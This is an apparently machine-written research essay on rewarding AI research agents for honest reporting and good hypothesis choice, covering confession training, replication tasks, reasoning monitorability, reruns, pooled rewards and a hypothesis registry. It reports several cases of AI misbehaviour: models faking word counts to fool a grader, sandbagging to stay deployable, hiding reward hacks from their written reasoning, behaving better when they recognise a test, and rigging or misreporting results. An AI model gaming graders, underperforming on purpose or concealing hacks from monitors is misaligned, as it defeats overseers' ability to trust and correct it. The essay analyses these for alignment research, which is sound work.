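In OpenAI's method, a model answers a request and then writes a confession, an account of whether it did what the request required. The model receives its usual reward for the answer and a separate reward for the honesty of the confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that cheated and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned. The confession therefore cannot lower the reward for the answer, much as an agent's report cannot change its selection reward.

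In a confession, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls.

A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues reply that honesty only has to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even if the judge can sometimes be fooled. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training on the answer reward favours the trick. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, the model still does better by confessing honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

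Checking a model's admission should often be easier than searching its whole answer for faults, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to what it did. For example, if a research agent admitted that it ran twelve configurations and reported only the best, a grader could quickly confirm this from the log.

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks limited how many words each sentence could have, and the judge was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing broken limits in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose steadily to nearly 100%.

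This is encouraging evidence for a separate reporting reward, since training improved honesty even while the model was learning to cheat on the main task. But counting words is a simple case, because the model only had to report that it had broken a clear rule. Choosing a misleading statistical analysis may not break any rule that the model can identify.

OpenAI also tested several other kinds of bad behaviour, comparing the model's confessions before and after training. Training generally made the model more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose, in which the instructions warned that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. A research agent could similarly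 disclose that it dropped some data without giving the real reason.

Models were also more likely to give a wrong confession when they were confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. This is a serious limitation for research reports, because an agent that reports a number from the wrong run, as happened in the submissions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, may not know it has done so. The grader would still have to check each number against the log.

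A confession also has a fixed structure, so it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. It doesn't prevent misconduct, because the reward for the answer is unchanged. If developers added confessions to a result-dependent reward, the agent could learn to p-hack and then admit it. Readers of the confession would know about the p-hacking, but false positives would still accumulate in the literature.

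The judge doesn't need to know the correct answers in advance, so OpenAI can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as special honesty tests. This matters if models behave better when they recognise a test. On one task, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Baum warns that an agent that can recognise alignment training may learn to follow safety rules only during that training. Developers should therefore apply a reporting reward to every study.

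### Rewarding execution when the hypothesis is fixed

Replication can train an agent to do careful experimental work without involving its choice of hypothesis. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 tasks, each made by removing one results figure from one of 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent receives the rest of the paper and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment and recreate the missing figure. If the original experiment is too large for those limits, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

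The team trained a 27-billion-parameter model called Faraday on 242 of these tasks. Faraday directs a much larger coding agent, and a separate judge model inspects the code, the files and a full record of the attempt. The judge scores five things from 0 to 1:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
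- how well the agent used its computing budget
- scientific integrity, including following instructions and not cheating

The reward is the average of the five scores. The agent never sees the scoring guide. The model that writes the guide doesn't see the original figure, but the judge does.

The judge rated Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the tasks Faraday had not trained on. Falck and colleagues also examined the cases where Faraday had the biggest advantage. In one, the coding agent tried to set a network's weights by hand after training failed, and Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. On the same task, GPT-5.5 nudged the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a favourable version to show. These examples show what training Faraday can achieve, but not how often. On the integrity score alone, Faraday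 only matched Claude.

The reward is only partly result-blind, because the marks for matching the original figure and for supporting the paper's claim both depend on how the experiment comes out. Suppose the claim is false. An agent that honestly fails to reproduce it could get full marks for the experiment, the budget and integrity but none for the match or the claim, which would give it a score of 0.6. An agent that faked a perfect match and lost all its integrity marks but no others would score 0.8.

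Adding scores creates this weakness. A gate would fix it by giving no reward to an attempt that fails the integrity check. The weakness may seldom have mattered in this training, because the team chose well-known papers and the agent usually had a real effect to find. It would matter much more for new hypotheses, most of which may be false. A result-blind version would remove the scores for the match and the claim, and show the judge the original figure only after it had scored the experiment.

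The judge is also an imperfect measure of good research. The team had experts rank attempts on the tasks where this judge disagreed most with a simpler one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.30. The experts' rankings are therefore an uncertain standard too, at least on these difficult cases.

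The training method's per-turn weights would be useful for a two-part reward. The judge assigns a weight to each of the agent's turns, and training scales the credit for that turn by its weight. In tests, this helped keep training stable. The weights divide a single score, but developers could adapt them to send the selection reward to the turns where the agent chose its hypothesis and the reporting reward to the turns where it wrote the report.

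### Leaks through shared weights and written reasoning

If one model chooses hypotheses and writes reports, both rewards change the same weights. Even when the formula keeps the rewards separate, a habit learned in one task could carry over to the other. For example, an agent that has learned to make its proposals persuasive to a judge might also write more persuasive reports.

Barak and colleagues see shared weights as a possible advantage. While writing its confession, the model can draw on its internal activity from the original task, including reasoning it never put into words, which a separate reporter couldn't do. They have not yet measured how much this improves confessions, and suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's. If the difference were small, there would be less reason to accept the risks of a shared model.

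A penalty can affect the wrong output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before.

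The comparison run is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning its hacks. A reporting reward that penalises suspicious reasoning could teach a research agent to manipulate its results without saying so in its reasoning. The grader should score the report against the log and leave the reasoning out of the reward. Developers could still read the reasoning to look for problems, as long as what they find does not affect training.

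They may not be able to rely on it for long. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Stronger base models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The team expects models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more capable. A log written by the software around the agent doesn't have this weakness.

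### Errors that survive a rerun

A rerun is independent only if it does not repeat the agent's mistakes. If a network can see the words it is supposed to predict, as sometimes happened while Si and colleagues were developing their system, running the code again will give the same high score. If developers simply reran the agent's code, the agent would gain nothing by lying in the report, but it could rig a type B experiment and earn 10 every time instead of an average of 1.25.

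How much a rerun can catch depends on what changes.

| What the independent party does | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code on the same data | Invented or altered numbers | Lucky results, bugs and rigged code |
| Runs the same code on new data | Lucky results as well | Bugs and rigged code |
| Writes new code from the locked plan and uses new data | Most bugs and rigged code as well | Unfair comparisons in the plan |

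If the plan called for a badly tuned baseline, even new code would not expose the problem unless the independent party was free to choose its own baseline.

Writing new code for every study would be slow for people, but agents like Faraday might be able to do it. Rewarding a replicating agent for results that support the original claim could make it too ready to confirm claims. Developers would need to train it on claims they know to be true and claims they know to be false, and reward it for telling them apart.

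An independent party can also fail to reproduce a real effect because the method is difficult. Complicated hypotheses would then fail more often, and the selection reward would favour easy ideas, as happened when Si and colleagues rewarded ideas for their measured performance. Positive controls would help. If the independent party could not reproduce a known effect in the same setting, developers could discard the rerun instead of counting it as a null result.

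### When one reward draws effort from the other

An agent that has no reason to lie may still put too little effort into its reports. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort on one task makes it harder to put effort into another, paying more for one draws effort away from the other.

A simple version of their model shows how this could happen to a research agent. Let $e_1$ be its effort on the report and $e_2$ its effort on choosing a hypothesis. It earns $r$ per unit of $e_1$ and $s$ per unit of $e_2$, and its effort costs

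$$\tfrac12 e_1^2+\tfrac12 e_2^2+\gamma e_1e_2$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete, for instance for space in the model's context or for a limited computing budget. When both efforts are positive, the agent does best with

$$e_1=\frac{r-\gamma s}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Raising the selection reward $s$ therefore lowers the effort the agent puts into the report. With $\gamma=0.5$ and both rewards at 1, the effort on the report is 0.67. If developers double the selection reward and keep the reporting reward at 1, that effort falls to zero. The agent gains nothing from a false claim, but its report may be full of careless errors.

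Developers could raise both rewards together, or give the agent a computing budget that it can use only for the report. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing tasks between jobs according to how easily employers can measure them, which is an argument for training a separate agent to write the report.

A research agent's report is usually much easier to grade than its choice of hypothesis, because the grader can check the report against a log. Developers may therefore be tempted to put most of the reward on the report, and the agent would then put most of its effort into writing polished reports on questions it had hardly thought about.

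## Rewarding choices over many studies

A single rerun shows whether one hypothesis held up, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent chooses hypotheses well. Developers could instead judge the agent's choices over many studies. Each study would earn only a result-blind reward for its plan and report. After perhaps a hundred studies, the agent would also receive a selection reward based on how its hypotheses turned out. This is also a proposal, and the closest evidence for it comes from the funding of human scientists.

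### How many studies it takes

Suppose one agent's hypotheses succeed 30% of the time and another's succeed 20% of the time, where success means a positive independent rerun. Someone picks one agent at random and looks at one of its studies. The chance that they picked the better agent starts at 50%, then rises to 60% if the study succeeded or falls to 47% if it failed. Even after ten studies each, the better agent has more successes only 60% of the time, and the worse agent has more 22% of the time.

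A standard formula gives the number of studies $n$ needed from each agent to tell success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 30% and 20%, this requires about 290 studies each.

| Success rates | Studies needed from each agent |
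|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | About 80 |
| 30% and 20% | About 290 |
| 30% and 25% | About 1,250 |
| 3% and 2% | About 3,800 |

The last row applies to ambitious research, where most hypotheses fail. If one agent's long shots succeed 50% more often than another's, it would take thousands of studies to show the difference.

These figures assume that the studies are independent. If an agent tests hypotheses in families of ten, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the number of studies needed rises from 290 to about 810. Even with independent studies, each agent has to complete about 2,900 if developers rerun only a random tenth of them.

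A success rate also doesn't account for importance, and weighting by importance makes the record noisier. Suppose one agent tests only type A hypotheses from the earlier example and another tests only type B, the long shots worth ten times as much. With the selection reward adjusted for false positives, the type B agent earns twice as much on average. Showing the difference would still take roughly 620 studies per agent, because a few large rewards make up most of the type B agent's total.

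### What pooling and delay do to learning

A long record measures an agent's success rate more reliably than a short one. If the true rate is 30%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points after one study and less than 5 after a hundred.

But training has to adjust individual choices, and a pooled reward is a poor guide to those. Let $r_i$ be the outcome of study $i$, $b$ the baseline and $s_i=\nabla\log\pi(h_i)$ the direction that makes the agent more likely to choose hypothesis $h_i$ again. For a batch of $K$ studies, the two possible updates are

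$$\text{separate credit: }\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-b)\,s_i$$

$$\text{pooled credit: }\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-b)\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\right)$$

If the studies are independent, pooled and separate credit produce the same update on average. But with pooled credit, each choice is also credited or blamed for the other $K-1$ outcomes, which makes the variance of the update about $K$ times as large. An agent that receives one total for 100 studies would need about 100 times as many studies to learn as reliably as one that receives each outcome separately.

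Pooling therefore suits decisions about a whole agent, such as which of several trained copies to keep. To teach an agent which hypotheses to choose, developers would do better to wait for the record and then credit each choice with its own outcome.

Delay is also a problem because training may have changed the agent by the time the outcomes arrive, so the recorded choices may be ones it no longer makes. Trainers can correct for this by weighting each outcome by how much more or less likely the current model is to make the same choice than the earlier model was. With a pooled reward, these weights multiply. If the current model is 5% more likely to make each of 100 choices, the combined weight is about 130, so one old batch could dominate the update.

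Waiting can provide better evidence of a result's importance, though not always a clear answer. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) note in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that the assessment of research results can remain subjective even in the long term. A developer who waits a year could see whether other researchers used a result, but might still have to judge how much that use mattered.

Developers could also average outcomes over similar hypotheses and use the average to reward later choices of the same kind. This is one way to build an updated judge. It reduces noise without combining unrelated choices, but an agent would get no extra reward for telling good hypotheses from bad ones of the same kind.

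### A pooled bonus can still reward misreporting

Spreading the selection reward over many studies doesn't by itself make the agent honest. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every success it reports in a batch of 100 studies. An agent with a 30% success rate gets about 30 if it reports honestly and 100 if it reports every null result as positive. Each false claim adds 1 to the total, just as it would if the developers rewarded each study separately.

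A bonus for reaching a threshold can be worse. If the agent gets a reward of 50 for reporting at least 40 successes and nothing otherwise, an honest agent with a 30% success rate has about a 2% chance of earning it. An agent with 39 successes can get the reward by falsely reporting one more.

Like the reward for a single study, the record therefore has to be based on results that the agent did not write, such as those from independent reruns.

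### Why exploration needs patience

The studies considered so far have been independent, but research projects often build on one another. A first attempt that fails may still have been worth making if success would have opened a better line of work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows how payment can encourage or discourage such attempts.

In the model, an employer hires a worker for two periods. In each period the worker can shirk, use a known method or try a new one with an unknown success rate. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success would make it look better than the known method. The worker can therefore try it in the first period, keep it if it succeeds and return to the known method if it fails.

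Let $p_1$ be the success rate of the known method, $\bar p_2$ the expected rate of the new one and $p_2^{+}$ its expected rate after one success. If the two methods cost the same, trying the new one produces more successes in total when

$$\bar p_2\ge\frac{p_1}{1+p_2^{+}-p_1}$$

Suppose the known method works 60% of the time. The new one has a 52% chance of working, which rises to 80% after a success. The new method is worth trying because 52% is above the 50% threshold. Trying it first gives an average of 1.224 successes over two periods, compared with 1.2 for the known method. A worker who cares only about the first period would still choose the known method.

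Manso points out that the gain from exploring grows with the number of periods. In this example, a worker who explores first and then sticks with whichever method the first result favours gets about 6.9 successes over ten periods, compared with 6 from using the known method throughout.

The employer in the model sees the worker's successes and failures but not which method the worker used. Manso works out the cheapest contract that gives the worker an incentive to explore.

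| First period | Second period | What the worker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A reward for lasting success |
| Failure | Success | A reward for recovering |
| Success | Failure | Nothing |
| Failure | Failure | Usually nothing, but sometimes a payment for the early failure |

The employer pays nothing for an early success because the known method is more likely to produce one. Waiting also lets the employer use the second result to help infer what the worker did in the first period. As a result, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

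Paying for an early failure makes sense when failure is a strong enough sign of exploration. In the example, the first attempt fails 48% of the time with the new method and 40% with the known one, so an early failure is 1.2 times as likely when the worker explores. Two successes in a row are only about 1.16 times as likely, so the early failure is better evidence of exploration. But paying for failure also tempts the worker to shirk, so the employer has to reward two successes as well.

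The employer must also commit to the plan in advance. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't reproduce the best contract for exploration, and in some cases can't motivate the worker to explore at all. Threatening to fire a worker after a failure discourages shirking but can push the worker back to the known method. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success encouraged innovation, as the theory predicts.

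The argument for rewarding long-term results applies more easily to research agents than the argument for rewarding failure. In this example, training can favour the new method only if it credits the first choice with all the results that follow. This is a reason to pool rewards across studies that depend on one another, despite the extra noise. However, developers can read the agent's log to see which method it tried, so they don't need to treat failure as evidence of exploration. Rewarding failure would also encourage the agent to run experiments badly.

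### Scientists with longer and freer funding

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known test with real scientists. It compared biomedical scientists chosen as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, with similar scientists funded by the NIH. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction. Its grants are also larger and longer than a typical NIH grant, which supports a particular project.

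HHMI chooses people who already look exceptional, so a simple comparison with other scientists would make its funding seem more effective than it is. The team drew its comparison group from scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to those whose records resembled those of HHMI investigators before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

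HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1% in their field and year. They also produced about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work after adjusting for age. They were more likely to move into new areas of research.

The increase in flops is evidence against the idea that HHMI simply picked scientists who were about to do better work, because such scientists should have had fewer flops. But total output rose by about the same proportion, so the extra flops could partly reflect a larger laboratory publishing more of everything. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain this way, since it was more than twice as large as the increase in output.

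HHMI may still have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show, such as an unpublished discovery or an unusual willingness to take risks. Weighting the comparison group by past publications can't remove that difference. Even if the programme itself caused the improvement, the comparison can't show whether the money, the time or the freedom contributed most.

### Later tests with grants

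Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's size from the effect of its length. They asked 4,175 professors at large US research universities to imagine receiving a grant, with a randomly chosen value between $100,000 and $2 million and a length between two and ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list of five that included riskier projects, faster work and more accurate work.

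Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. This fits Manso's argument that job security matters, because an untenured professor may lose the job before a risky project pays off. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Neither size nor length affected how often professors chose to improve accuracy.

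Professors also placed a low value on extra time. On average they would give up about $50,000 in funding to extend a grant by a year, and they valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for how the winners do research, which strengthens the concern about selection at HHMI. But the grants in their survey were hypothetical, and only about 3% of the professors they contacted completed it. A single grant would also change a researcher's situation less than a whole career at HHMI.

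Grant renewals are real decisions that resemble a selection reward based on a record, because reviewers can see what earlier funding produced. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured the risk of 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 in four ways. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for differences between scientists, grants and institutions.

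| Sign of risk | Drop in renewal rate, percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually extreme outcomes, good or bad | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A turn away from the scientist's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Some of this penalty may be justified, since funders have limited money and risky projects can be bad ones. But among grants that were renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, so reviewers may have been too strict. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the HHMI comparison could not show whether NIH reviewers penalise risk, because a programme can encourage more risk than the NIH does even if NIH reviewers don't penalise it. Their own study is observational and covers only proposals that had already been funded once.

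For research agents, the renewals suggest that judging past work doesn't automatically make an evaluator tolerate failure. The evaluator also has to wait long enough and give enough weight to rare successes. FQxI's *Risky Business* quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who would like agencies to fund more people, let them explore and evaluate them afterwards. The article adds that researchers, like funders, tend to like only the risks that pay off. A developer who discards copies of an agent after ten disappointing studies would often discard the better copy.

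### A public registry of hypotheses

A long record of studies is informative only if it includes the failures, many of which are never published. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central public registry to fill this gap for AI systems.

Before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test, an AI system would have to file each hypothesis in a structured, machine-readable form. Filing by hand is extra work for human researchers, but an agent's software could do it with one automatic request, so anyone who avoided the registry would have to do so deliberately. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get laboratories to agree on a registry and comply with it.

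They suggest two ways to use the entries in training. The first is to train models on failed hypotheses. Evidence from chemistry suggests this could help even with modest amounts of data. In one study they describe, a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

Another study started with a model that predicted the products of chemical reactions with 52.9% accuracy. Reinforcement learning with 22 successful reactions and 748 artificial failures raised this to 58.6%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training on the successes alone. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better than reinforcement learning with the same failures. Records of failure therefore seem most useful where successes are scarce, as they are for ambitious hypotheses. Predicting a reaction is a much narrower task than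 choosing a research question, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

The second use is to reward models for proposing hypotheses unlike those already in the registry. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to propose new hypotheses from about 100 papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different providers' models. Drawing ten hypotheses from ten models rather than from a single model raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. A registry would let developers see this overlap across laboratories and discourage it.

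To support a selection reward, each entry would also need a fixed time, the identity of the agent and eventually an independent outcome.

### How mass registration could distort the record

Filing a hypothesis would take an agent almost no effort, so it could file thousands. If the selection reward depended on the number of successes, an agent that registered 1,000 hypotheses with a 20% success rate would earn more, with 200 successes, than a more careful agent that registered 100 with a 30% success rate and had 30. An agent could also register opposite predictions and later draw attention to whichever came true.

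Using the success rate instead of the total would help, but only if unfinished studies count. Suppose 20% of an agent's hypotheses are true. The agent runs a private pilot of each one, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and completes only the studies with positive pilots. About 80% of the remaining hypotheses are true, and 65% would pass a rerun with the same error rates. If the agent had completed every study, only 20% would have passed. The pilots may be good research practice, but the success rate among completed studies would greatly overstate how well the agent initially chose its hypotheses.

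Mass registration could also spoil the training data. If a model learned to treat untested hypotheses as failures, it might avoid good ideas that nobody had tried. Rewarding originality would encourage agents to file strange, unlikely hypotheses. A laboratory could also flood the registry with plausible ideas so that its competitors' later proposals looked unoriginal.

Developers could limit each agent to a fixed number of registrations for a given computing budget, and require it to log pilots as well as full experiments. They could also count every abandoned hypothesis as a failure, which would stop agents from hiding their bad choices. But this would give an agent a reason to finish a hopeless study in case it got a lucky result, when a good researcher would stop and use the computing time for something else. A fairer rule would reduce the agent's reward according to how much computing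 it used, so that it would lose less by abandoning a bad idea early than by pursuing it to the end.
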